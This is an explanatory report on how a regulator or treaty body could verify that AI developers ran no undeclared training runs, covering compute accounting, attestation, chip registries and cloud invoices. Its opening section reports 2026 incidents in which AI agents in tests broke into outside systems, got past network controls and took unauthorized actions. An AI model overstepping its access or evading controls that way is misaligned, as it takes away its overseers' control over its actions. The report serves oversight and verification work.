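# Checking that no undeclared AI training runs took place

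## What training records prove and what they leave out

AI developers train their most capable models on thousands of specialised chips that run for weeks or months. Several proposals for governing AI would put rules on that training, such as safety tests, limits on size or temporary halts. These rules need a verifier (a regulator, auditor or treaty body) to judge whether a developer's declarations are true and complete. The verifier has to check the declared training runs and also check that there were no undeclared runs, meaning training above the agreed size that is missing from the declarations. Good records help a great deal with checking declared runs, but much less with showing that no others took place.

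### The training pauses of 2026

In 2026 two leading developers, OpenAI first, told the public that they had paused certain training. In July, AI agents in OpenAI's own tests broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and on July 20 OpenAI shut down the container service it used for training, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. On August 18, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that for two weeks it had stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour, on its "latest models intended for deployment". Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, while smaller-scale training and evaluations continued. As worded, the two-week pause did not cover pretraining (the earlier stage, in which a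 model learns from a large body of data) or models that OpenAI had no plan to deploy. OpenAI acknowledged in a later post that the pause "did not halt all research".

A second pause followed in September, after an agent in a training run reached an outside chatbot through a gap in the network controls. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, as quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The phrase "with tool-use" could limit all three activities or only inference (running a trained model). Business Standard took the pause to cover all training of those models. Exame's *OpenAI pausa treinamento de modelo avançado após 'fuga' de agentes* (2026) took it to cover training with tools, and noted that OpenAI had not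 said how long the pause would last or which other models it affected. On October 23 OpenAI said that training had resumed on October 1, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, describes incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. According to OODA Loop's *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, the company paused outside cyber evaluations of pre-release models, briefly paused its in-house tests of such models, and stopped using the higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by the time of the post. In a later filing for a share offering, Anthropic said it had also delayed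 the pretraining of a new frontier base model while it strengthened its safeguards against theft. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* puts that delay at more than a month.

OpenAI's August statement mentions no outside check of the pause. Neither do the reports on the September halt and its end in the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites*, The Straits Times and NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. Two AI safety nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, each sent a researcher into OpenAI between July 21 and August 11. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they reviewed the company's system for monitoring its agents, as it stood on or before July 21. The reported scope did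 not include checking whether training had stopped.

None of these reports suggests that either company broke its pause, but outsiders have little evidence either way. A company that says it has paused is making a claim about everything its chips did over some period, so even an accurate list of the jobs that ran supports that claim only if it is complete. Anthropic's own post, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), called for "a lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing", and most of the difficulty is in making such a mechanism verifiable.

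### What a signature protects

A developer can use hashes and digital signatures to show that its records have not been altered. A hash is a short string of fixed length that a public procedure computes from a file. Changing one character of the file changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash under the standard procedures. If a developer gives the verifier the hash of a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model during training) in March and substitutes a different checkpoint in June, the hashes will not match. A signer creates a digital signature with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm who signed the text and that it has not changed since.

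In hardware attestation, the chip signs the statement about what ran, so the statement does not rest on the developer's word alone. This builds on secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved system software. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that has not had formal peer review, describes a form of secure boot with a private key that the chip's owner cannot read or overwrite without leaving evidence. The approved software can then sign messages about the chip's activity.

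Each entry in a hash-chained log includes the hash of the one before it, which protects the order of entries as well as their content. If someone later deletes or edits entry 16, the hash stored in entry 17 no longer matches the entry before it, and correcting entry 17 creates the same mismatch in entry 18. A verifier that has kept a copy of the latest hash can therefore detect a change anywhere in the history up to that point.

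All of this depends on someone having logged the run. Suppose a developer with 100,000 AI chips has a log that lists 40 training runs for the year. The log would be identical whether the developer carried out only those 40 runs or also a 41st that it never logged, so no test that uses only the log can tell the two cases apart. Longer keys, better hashes, or publishing the log so that outsiders can watch for deletions would not change that.

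Attestation can do somewhat better if every chip must regularly sign a report of what it has been running. A missing report is then a warning, and the verifier no longer depends on the developer choosing to make an entry. This works only for chips that are on the verifier's list and whose owners cannot secretly switch the feature off. Baker and colleagues count switching it off as a form of tampering, call for random inspections where the chip can reveal tampering but not prevent it, and expect that attackers could break today's implementations. Developers can also look for gaps themselves. The Insider reports that OpenAI now gives every research job an identifier in a central control system and continually checks for models running outside it. This is the right kind of check, but outsiders would have to trust the company's report of the result.

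### Correctness and completeness

Nuclear inspectors faced the same gap decades ago, and their terms fit it well. A declaration is correct if what it contains is true, and complete if it omits nothing the developer should have declared. Iraq made the distinction urgent. It belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly inspected the nuclear material it had declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors with far wider powers found a large secret uranium enrichment programme. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, a research centre the agency had been visiting for years, and some at sites Iraq had never declared. As part of its response, the IAEA's board approved the Model Additional Protocol in 1997. States that adopt it must declare much more of their nuclear industry and admit inspectors to places beyond those where they have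 declared nuclear material. Baker and colleagues started from an IAEA framework in developing their own, and define a complete declaration of AI computing as one that omits no large cluster and no large use of a cluster.

The best evidence of correctness for AI training is a training transcript, which contains the code, data order, settings and checkpoints a verifier needs to repeat part of a run and compare results. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists both proof of learning (evidence that a given training process produced a given model) and the verification of computing workloads as unsolved. Even a perfect transcript would cover only one run and would not show whether others took place.

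### Four kinds of omission

There are four ways for training to be missing from the declarations, and they call for different evidence.

A *shadow run* is an undeclared run on a cluster that the verifier knows about. For example, the hypothetical developer might use 10,000 of its 100,000 chips for a month on a run it doesn't declare. The verifier knows the building and has counted the chips, but it lacks an account of how they were used over time.

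In *unlogged continued pretraining*, a developer declares a model, hands over a training transcript that ends at a certain checkpoint, and then trains the model further. Every step in the transcript may check out when the verifier repeats it, because the transcript is accurate up to that checkpoint. The extra training can also be small compared with the original run, so a method that detects the training of a whole new model might miss it.

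Another kind of omission is the *job declared as something else*. The developer records the chip time, but as something such as inference for customers or routine testing. The totals add up, so a verifier that only compares totals will find nothing wrong. This matters more in a pause with exemptions, because someone has to decide which jobs are exempt. When OpenAI held back its largest reinforcement learning run and continued with "smaller-scale training", the company itself decided which runs counted as smaller-scale.

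An *off-book cluster* is a set of AI chips that the verifier has not been told about. Even a complete account of the known clusters does not show what an off-book cluster did. The verifier has to find the chips first, for example through sales records, electricity use or a whistleblower.

### The four claims a verifier has to establish

Baker and colleagues break the task into four subgoals, each of which is a claim. If all four claims are true, no large-scale use of AI chips broke the rules.

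| Subgoal | Claim | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | The declared uses happened as declared | A job declared as something else |
| 1B | The declared uses comply with the rules | An openly declared run that skipped a required test |
| 2A | Known clusters had no undeclared large-scale uses | A shadow run, or unlogged continued pretraining |
| 2B | No undeclared large-scale clusters exist | An off-book cluster |

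Subgoals 2A and 2B together amount to completeness because every training run uses chips that the verifier either knows about or does not. 2A rules out undeclared runs on the chips it knows about, and 2B rules out the existence of any others.

A developer could do half of a run on known chips and half on hidden ones, with each half too small to count as a violation of either subgoal. To rule out a run of a given size, Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier set the limit for each subgoal at half that size, which roughly doubles the precision that every method must reach. A developer could also declare a training run as some other kind of job. Its chip time would be accounted for, so it could pass a check under 2A, and the verifier would discover that a training run was missing only by testing whether the declared job was what the developer called it. In practice, then, completeness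 also depends on 1A.

Under this framework, a verification scheme's overall chance of detecting a hidden run is roughly that of its weakest subgoal, because a developer set on hiding a run would choose the route on which it was least likely to be caught. Suppose a verifier would catch 95% of shadow runs and 30% of off-book clusters (both figures invented). Its chance of catching a developer able to use either route would be about 30%, and raising the 95% to 99% would add almost nothing. Baker and colleagues say this is a simplification, because hiding a whole cluster may cost so much that the developer takes the riskier route. Their framework also covers only large-scale use, which they define as thousands of high-end chips working for multiple months. Methods that rely on sampling and approximation may be unable to tell a much smaller violation from noise.

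### Units for measuring a run

To say how large a run a method could miss, the verifier needs three units.

- A *FLOP* is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Multiplying 1.5 by 2.25 is one FLOP, and the size of a training run is the total number of them.
- A *chip-hour* is one AI chip available for one hour. The hypothetical developer's 100,000 chips provide 2.4 million chip-hours a day.
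- *Model FLOP utilisation* (MFU) is the share of a chip's theoretical peak that goes into the operations the model requires, not counting any that the chip repeats to save memory. A chip with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second that performs 4 × 10^14 required operations per second has an MFU of 40%.

They fit together in one line:

training FLOP = chip-hours × 3,600 × peak FLOP per second × MFU

If the developer's chips were all the type used in the MFU example, they could perform about 10^26 FLOP in 30 days. A two-week pause would contain 33.6 million chip-hours, enough for about 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP. If exempt work took up 5% of those hours, the exempt hours alone would be enough for 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP of training.

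The verifier can in principle count chips and hours, but it usually has to estimate MFU, and an error in that estimate can leave enough compute for a hidden run. Suppose the developer declares a job that would fill all 100,000 chips for 30 days at 40% MFU, but achieves 50%. The job finishes in 24 days. The remaining six days provide 14.4 million chip-hours, or about 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP at the higher rate, and a verifier that assumed 40% would think the declared job had used the chips for all 30 days. Baker and colleagues list estimating the best achievable MFU for a given job on a given cluster as an open research problem.

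## Deciding what size of run must be ruled out

A verifier cannot show that a developer did no undeclared training at all. An engineer who adjusts a small model on one chip for an hour has trained it, and no way of accounting for thousands of chips is precise enough to exclude that. The bare claim also gives no dates and does not settle whose training counts. A narrower version is testable:

> Between 1 January and 31 December, neither the developer nor any company it controls carried out an undeclared training run above 10^25 FLOP, on its own chips or anyone else's.

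Once the verifier knows what size of run the claim must rule out, it can work out how many chip-hours the smallest such run would need. If fewer chip-hours than that remain unexplained on the known clusters, no such run took place there. If more remain unexplained, one may have taken place, and the verifier has to look further. The size, dates, companies and kinds of training that the claim covers determine how precise the evidence must be and how much training a developer may leave undeclared without breaking any rule.

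### A hypothetical fleet of 100,000 chips

The hypothetical developer has 100,000 chips for one year, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second and running at 40% MFU. This provides 876 million chip-hours, or about 1.26 × 10^27 FLOP. The assumed peak is close to the 989 trillion FLOP per second of Nvidia's H100, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives more than 100,000 H100s as an example of what developers use to train the most advanced systems.

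The limits proposed for AI training runs differ by up to a factor of a thousand. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI, four of which would ban training above a fixed size, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. The lowest limit comes from a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The draft would also ban using more than 10^23 FLOP to train an existing model further, and would require approval for any run above 10^22 FLOP.

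Government rules have set thresholds in the middle of this range. The EU's AI Act uses 10^25 FLOP. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 required developers to report systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

| Run size (FLOP) | Chip-hours | Share of the fleet's year | Time on the whole fleet | Rule or proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
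| 10^27 | 694 million | 79% | 289 days | Ban in two of the proposals |
| 10^26 | 69 million | 7.9% | 29 days | Former US reporting rule |
| 10^25 | 6.9 million | 0.8% | 2.9 days | EU threshold |
| 10^24 | 690,000 | 0.08% | 7 hours | Ban in the draft treaty |
| 10^23 | 69,000 | 0.008% | 42 minutes | Draft treaty's limit on further training |
| 10^22 | 6,900 | 0.0008% | 4 minutes | Draft treaty's approval rule |

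A 10^26 run would be hard to hide within a month, because it would need about 96,000 of the 100,000 chips for 30 days. A 10^25 run would need about 9,600 chips for 30 days, or about 800 for a year. If the verifier halves the 10^25 limit to allow for a run split between known and hidden chips, as Baker and colleagues suggest, it must be able to detect a gap of 3.5 million chip-hours, or 0.4% of the fleet's annual chip-hours.

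These chip-hour figures depend on how the rule counts a FLOP. Many chips perform operations faster on numbers stored at lower precision. If a lower-precision format doubled the peak to 2 × 10^15 FLOP per second and MFU stayed at 40%, a 10^25 run would need only 3.5 million chip-hours. The EU counts operations equally at every precision. Scher and colleagues would count either the operations performed or their equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher. Under either rule, a cautious verifier would base its calculation on the fastest format the chips can use for training.

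### What developers must already declare

Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP counts as posing "systemic risk" unless its developer persuades the European Commission otherwise. The developer then has extra duties, such as testing the model and reporting serious incidents. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will reach it. Companies allocate computing power well in advance, so the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) call for developers to estimate training compute before the main pretraining run begins. If the estimate is above the threshold, the developer may have to notify the Commission before the run starts.

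The notification gives the estimated total, to two significant figures, and explains how the developer calculated it. The developer may use either the formula for training FLOP given above or an estimate of the operations based on the model's design. For many large language models, that estimate is about six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the model) times the number of tokens (the word fragments it trains on).

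The estimate has to be accurate to within 30%, in the developer's best judgement. That is reasonable for deciding whether a model is above a threshold, but far too loose for compute accounting. If the hypothetical developer declared runs that add up to half its fleet's yearly capacity, a 30% error in that total would be about 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP, enough for 19 undeclared runs of 10^25 FLOP. A verifier would need the underlying records of chips and hours as well as the estimates.

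The notification also covers only one model, and only companies that place models on the EU market have to make it. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The European Commission does treat some internal use as placing a model on the market, for example when the model is essential to a service the company provides to others. But a developer that trained a large model purely for research, with no plan to offer it in Europe, would probably have nothing to notify under the Act, even though a treaty on all large runs would require it to declare the training.

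These duties began on 2 August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce them, including with fines, a year later, as Euronews reported in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Although the guidelines are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act, the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

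The EU amended the Act in 2026, and the Act will not take full effect until 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026. Among other changes, the amendments postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems (Mondaq, *EU AI Act News*). The Commission must also adjust the 10^25 threshold when technology makes that necessary, so a verifier should state the figure in its claim rather than refer to "the EU threshold".

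California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, sets a threshold of 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes. It mainly requires developers to publish a safety framework, publish a report when they release a new model, and report serious incidents. It does not require them to give the state a list of their training runs, so a verifier has little to check for completeness.

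### Whose training counts, and on whose chips

If a subsidiary or a paid contractor carries out a training run, the parent company can truthfully say that it trained nothing. The European Commission handles part of this problem by looking at who puts the model on the market. If one company has another develop a model and then offers it under its own name, the first company is responsible. For a model built by a consortium, the coordinator is usually responsible. This approach works once there is a product on the market, but an undeclared run may never lead to one. Scher and colleagues avoid the problem by proposing a rule that would make each government responsible for preventing runs above the limit by anyone in its jurisdiction. A verifier checking a single developer needs to name the subsidiaries and joint ventures that the check covers, and to include training that others do on the developer's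 behalf.

Renting complicates the arithmetic, whether the developer rents chips from others or rents out its own. If the hypothetical developer rents another 20,000 chips from a cloud company for the year, it gains about 175 million chip-hours, enough for 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP. An account of its own 100,000 chips would not include any of that. If it rents out 10,000 of its own chips, the account will include its customers' training. The verifier therefore has to define the runs by who ordered them, and then account for every chip on which such a run could have taken place.

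When a company further trains another company's model, the European Commission generally treats it as responsible for a new model only if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, and the original model is in the systemic-risk class, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. If the original model was trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, however, another company could add almost 10^26 FLOP without reaching the threshold. That would take the hypothetical fleet nearly 8% of the year.

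The one-third rule does not apply when the original developer does the further training itself. The Commission treats that training as part of the same model's lifecycle, and the developer must keep its documentation up to date. This makes sense for documentation, but a verifier concerned about unlogged continued pretraining also needs a limit on how much training a developer can add without declaring it. Scher and colleagues set this limit at 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of their limit for a new model.

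### Which work counts as training

Much of the computing that goes into a model takes place outside its main pretraining run. Developers use existing models to generate synthetic training data, train reward models to score other models' answers, and train smaller models on the outputs of larger ones (distillation). They also run many unsuccessful experiments. The Commission's guidelines and the draft treaty differ in how they treat this work.

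| Work | Commission's guidelines | Scher and colleagues' draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts towards the model's total | Counts as a training run |
| Generating synthetic data that stays private | Counts, including samples the developer discards | Outside the definition of training |
| Generating synthetic data that is public | Need not count | Outside the definition of training |
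| Training a reward model | Need not count towards the main model | Counts as a separate training run |
| Training the larger model used in distillation | Need not count towards the smaller model | Counts as a separate training run |
| Failed experiments that only teach the staff something | Need not count | Counts as a training run if it adjusts a model's parameters |

The two approaches measure different things. The Commission wants to know how capable a particular model is likely to be, so it adds up the work that went into that model. Scher and colleagues want to limit training itself, so they define a run as any process that adjusts a model's parameters by learning or search, including large searches for the best training settings.

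The draft treaty's approach is the better starting point for checking completeness. Suppose the hypothetical developer spends 10^26 FLOP on a run, then deletes the model. If its staff learned something from the run but reused nothing, the Commission would not count it towards the next model. Yet the run took up 8% of the fleet's chip time for the year, and while it was under way it looked the same as a run whose model the developer meant to keep. If developers could leave out abandoned runs, the verifier would have to take their word for how a large block of chip time was used. It is safer to require developers to declare every run above the limit and note what became of it.

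The Commission's rule covers the generation of synthetic data, which the draft treaty's definition leaves out. Generating data can take a lot of computing without adjusting any parameters, and the chips do much the same work as when they answer customers' questions. The same is true when a model in reinforcement learning produces many attempts at a task before learning from the best ones. A verifier that asks only about parameter updates would see a small training job and a large amount of what looks like customer use. If it asks developers to declare data generation for training as a separate category, it can compare the two.

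### Choosing the dates

A run that fits within the period being checked takes up a larger share of the computing when that period is shorter. On the hypothetical fleet, a 10^25 run would take up 0.8% of a year's chip-hours, 9.6% of a 30-day month's, or 21% of those in a two-week pause. Checking each month separately therefore makes a quick run stand out much more. It helps little with a slow one, because a run that used 800 chips all year would take up only 0.8% of each month's chip-hours.

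Runs can also span two periods. If a run of 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP starts in October and ends in March, each calendar year might contain only 0.9 × 10^25. A rule that counted each year separately would miss it. The simplest remedy is to require developers to declare any run active during the period and count its full size, including work done before and after the period. The European Commission avoids the problem by keeping a cumulative total for each model, with no annual reset.

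Limiting the size of unmonitored clusters can also make slow runs impractical. Scher and colleagues would require monitoring for any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s. At the example's speed and MFU, 16 chips would need almost five years to reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP. They could reach 10^22 FLOP, where runs start to require approval, in about 18 days. The cluster limit therefore protects much better against runs near the ban than against runs that only require approval.

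### Why a fixed limit gets harder to check

Suppose the verifier checks all the records for the hypothetical fleet and still cannot explain 1% of the chip-hours (an invented figure). Those chip-hours could supply about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, so the verifier can rule out a 10^26 FLOP run but not a 10^25 FLOP run. If the developer expands to 400,000 chips and 1% of the chip-hours are still unexplained, they could supply 5 × 10^25 FLOP. To rule out a 10^25 FLOP run, the verifier would then have to get the unexplained share below about 0.2%, whereas just under 0.8% would have been enough before the expansion.

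Koopmanschap and Barten call the size at which a method stops working its "enforcement breaking point". In the example, compute accounting's breaking point is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP at first and 5 × 10^25 FLOP after the expansion. Fleets may well grow this fast. O'Gara and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing used in the largest training runs more than quadrupled each year over the previous decade. Developers needed much larger or faster fleets to sustain that growth, although run size and fleet size need not grow at the same rate.

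Developers are finding ways to reach the same capability with less computing. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Anson Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computing needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At the central rate, a result that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^25 in a little over two years. The estimate is based on how well models predicted text, using data from 2012 to 2023, so the rate for a specific dangerous skill in 2026 could be quite different.

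Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and that training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. Both estimates are below the EU's threshold, although the paper described such models as near the frontier in late 2025. This is one reason its proposed limit is so low. A lower limit covers more of the models that matter but requires much finer accounting. At 10^24 FLOP, the verifier in the example would have to explain all but 0.08% of the chip-hours.

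If regulators lowered the limit to keep pace with a fixed level of capability, the verifier would have to find smaller runs in a growing fleet. If the fleet quadrupled each year and the computing needed for that capability halved every eight months, the share of the fleet's chip-hours that the verifier had to find would shrink by a factor of about 11 in one year, from 0.8% to 0.07%.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden clusters to fail first, because small facilities look much like ordinary buildings. They are more optimistic about known chips, because a smaller limit does not by itself weaken a system that watches each chip. But they assume on-site inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and the power to switch off any chip whose work remains in doubt. A verifier that can only compare totals cannot switch off doubtful chips, and a lower limit would weaken its conclusions about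 known clusters too.

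## Counting chips against inventories, cloud invoices and company accounts

The developer declared that the hypothetical fleet has 100,000 chips. If the true figure were 101,000, the extra 1,000 chips could perform about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP in a year, enough for a run above the 10^25 limit. Even a perfect account of what the declared chips did would not include that run. The verifier therefore has to check the count against records that the developer did not write.

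### Which record to start from

A verifier with the developer's list of chips and a supplier's shipping records can compare them in either direction. If it picks 500 chips from the developer's list and looks for them in the shipping records, it tests whether the list is correct, because it would find a listed chip that nobody had shipped but not a chip missing from the list. To test whether the list is complete, it has to pick 500 chips from the shipping records and look for them on the list. Financial auditors call a check that starts from the company's own books vouching, and one that starts from outside documents tracing.

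Tracing can work well even with a small sample. If suppliers shipped 101,000 chips and the developer listed 100,000 of them, a random sample of 500 shipped chips has a 99% chance of including at least one that is missing from the list. With only 400 chips missing, the chance is still 86%. But these figures assume the shipping records are complete. If the verifier doesn't know about a supplier, its chips are in neither set of records and no sample will include them.

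The verifier can look for unknown suppliers by going through the developer's bank records and asking about every large payment that doesn't match a known contract. Where it can, it should also get each document from the other party, such as the invoice from the cloud company or the lease from the landlord, because a developer that left chips out of its declaration may well have left them out of its own delivery list too.

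### Adding up the chips

Once the verifier has the outside records, the sum is simple:

chips to be explained = opening stock + deliveries + rentals − retirements − resales

In this invented example, all the changes take place on 1 January.

| Item | Outside evidence | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | Last year's inspected count | 82,000 |
| Deliveries | Suppliers' shipping records | +15,000 |
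| Rentals | Cloud companies' invoices | +10,000 |
| Retirements | Inspection of the scrapped chips | −4,000 |
| Resales | Buyers' records | −2,000 |
| Chips to be explained | | 101,000 |
| Chips declared | | 100,000 |
| Gap | | 1,000 |

A gap of 1,000 chips doesn't prove that there is a hidden cluster, because the chips could be spares in a warehouse or replacements for faulty ones that the developer hasn't returned yet. If the records include serial numbers, the verifier can ask about those specific chips. Serial numbers also expose errors that cancel out in the totals. For example, a developer might fail to list 1,000 chips delivered that year but still list 1,000 others that it no longer has.

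The verifier needs the strongest evidence for chips that the developer subtracts from its total, because the developer no longer has to explain the work of any chip it claims to have scrapped or sold. Chips that the developer owns but rents to customers stay in the total, and the customers' contracts help explain the hours those chips ran.

With the 10^25 limit halved, just under 400 missing chips could use up the verifier's margin of 3.5 million chip-hours in a year. So the count would have to be accurate to within 0.4%, even if the verifier knew exactly what every counted chip did.

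When chips started work matters as much as how many there are. If the 15,000 delivered chips started work 30 days before the developer said they did, they would have had 10.8 million undeclared chip-hours, enough for about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That exceeds what 1,000 missing chips could do in the whole year. Shipping records don't show when chips started work, because chips can wait weeks or months for installation, according to *AI Chip Owners* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates who owns and uses the world's AI chips. The verifier also needs evidence of when each batch was ready to run, such as the test results on which the buyer accepted it.

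### Manufacturers' sales and serial numbers

Chip makers' sales records are the best place to start because few companies are involved. Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes almost all advanced processors and that only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. A verifier with access to these companies could check a chip maker's reported output against the parts it bought. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its component estimates describes a rough public version of this check, which compares estimated chip sales with supplies of silicon wafers, packaging and memory, after adjusting for stocks the makers still hold.

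Public sales figures are much less precise than the makers' internal records. The companies do not disclose unit sales for most chips, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its sales data relies on estimates, many of them based on revenue.

Even a maker's internal records may not show which developer received its chips. Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, often sells to companies that assemble servers, and it records the revenue when it delivers to them. The verifier would then need the assembler's records to find out who received the servers. Many chips have also not yet reached a buyer. At the end of 2025 Nvidia held $21 billion of inventory, about 30% of its recent quarterly sales, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its ownership data.

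Google poses a different problem because it designs its own chips, called TPUs. It owns about a quarter of the world's AI computing capacity, most of it in TPUs, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). No independent chip company sells TPUs to Google as its own product, the way Nvidia sells chips to Microsoft. The closest thing to a seller's records outside Google would be those of Broadcom, which supplies the TPUs, and of the factories that make them.

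### Registries, location checks and customs data

A chip registry records the serial number, owner and location of every chip. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include one. How well a registry can show that a developer's declaration is complete depends on who fills it in. If manufacturers register each chip as it leaves the factory, and buyer and seller both report every transfer, the verifier can check that the developer declared every chip registered to it. If owners register their own chips, the registry is just another declaration. Millions of chips are also already in use, and any new registry would have to rely on old sales records, declarations and inspections to cover them.

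*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes two ways to confirm that registered chips are where they should be. Inspectors can visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. This could begin straight away if the owners allowed it. Alternatively, each chip could prove its location remotely by signing replies to servers around the world. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be within about 300 kilometres of the server.

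The remote method protects the owner's privacy better, but it could not tell two data centres in the same city apart. Like other reports that chips sign, it also depends on the chip's private key staying secret, because anyone who extracted the key could answer from somewhere else. Both methods are better at showing that registered chips have not moved than at finding unregistered ones.

Customs records show what an importer brought into a country and when, so comparing them with a later count can reveal missing chips. For example, Bloomberg reporting cited by Epoch AI suggests that the Malaysian data centres of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, held tens of thousands fewer chips than the company had imported from Nvidia. The allegation remains unproven.

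Customs data miss chips that never cross a border. The importer may be a distributor rather than the final user, and AI servers can be hard to pick out because tariff codes cover broad classes of electronics. The Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, also says in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* that existing laws make it difficult to collect detailed data on smuggled chips.

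### Cloud bills and reserved capacity

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Ownership records would list most of their chips under companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, so cloud invoices matter more for checking these developers.

A detailed cloud bill can list the type and number of chips, the dates and the location. Customers pay for on-demand rental by the hour, so the bill is a fairly good record of when the developer had the chips. A developer that reserves a block of capacity pays for it whether or not it uses it, so the bill shows how many chips were available but not whether they were used.

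A bill that gives only a sum of money is much less useful. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour for chips similar to Nvidia's H100. At those prices, the 6.9 million chip-hours in a 10^25 run would cost between $10 million and $21 million. A bill for $100 million could cover from 33 million to 67 million chip-hours, a difference large enough for almost five such runs.

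Reselling can make a verifier count the same chip more than once. Microsoft rents some capacity from smaller cloud companies and resells it to its own customers, so one chip might appear in the smaller company's assets, Microsoft's bills and the developer's invoices. The verifier has to trace each contract to the physical chips and count each chip once. It also has to look for computing that never appears on an ordinary invoice, such as computing a cloud company supplied in return for shares in the developer.

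### Fixed-asset registers and depreciation

A developer's accountants record the chips it owns in a fixed-asset register, which typically gives the purchase date, cost and location of each item or batch. The verifier can compare the register with suppliers' shipments and with what inspectors find on site. The verifier can also use it to check chips that the developer says it has retired, because a chip with no remaining book value may still work.

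Published accounts contain much less detail. Companies usually report a total for equipment and a yearly depreciation charge, which spreads the equipment's cost over the years they expect to use it. If the hypothetical developer paid $35,000 for each of 100,000 chips and spread the cost over five years, its yearly charge would be $700 million. A verifier that wrongly assumed a six-year life would calculate that the developer had bought 120,000 chips.

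A developer may also control chips that are missing from its register. Rented chips are on the cloud company's books, and others may belong to a joint venture or a company set up for one project. Epoch AI notes this about some of the data centres it attributes to xAI, now owned by SpaceX.

An audit of the accounts only partly closes these gaps. Companies usually have more reason to overstate their assets than to understate them, so auditors spend much of their effort confirming that listed assets exist. They also tolerate errors too small to influence investors. Leaving out 1,000 chips at $35,000 each would be a $35 million error, which might not matter to the auditor of a company with billions in revenue but would matter a great deal to the verifier.

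### Anthropic's share filing

Purchase commitments and leases show how much capacity a developer has arranged for the future. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed an unusually large set of them in its S-1, the document US regulators require before a company sells shares to the public. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and related infrastructure in the first half of the year, including $2.38 billion on serving customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion went on training, research and the company's own use of its models.

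The filing also names suppliers. Anthropic has agreed to pay Broadcom about $161 billion to rent TPU equipment and Amazon at least $110 billion for cloud capacity. It also has large deals with Google, Microsoft, SpaceXAI, Nscale, Lambda and AMD. Tom's Hardware puts the total for the named deals at roughly $800 billion, but that sum mixes minimum payments, maximum payments and estimates. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) uses a much lower total and reports that Anthropic plans to set up its own data centres. If it does, a verifier will have to rely less on cloud bills and more on construction and equipment records.

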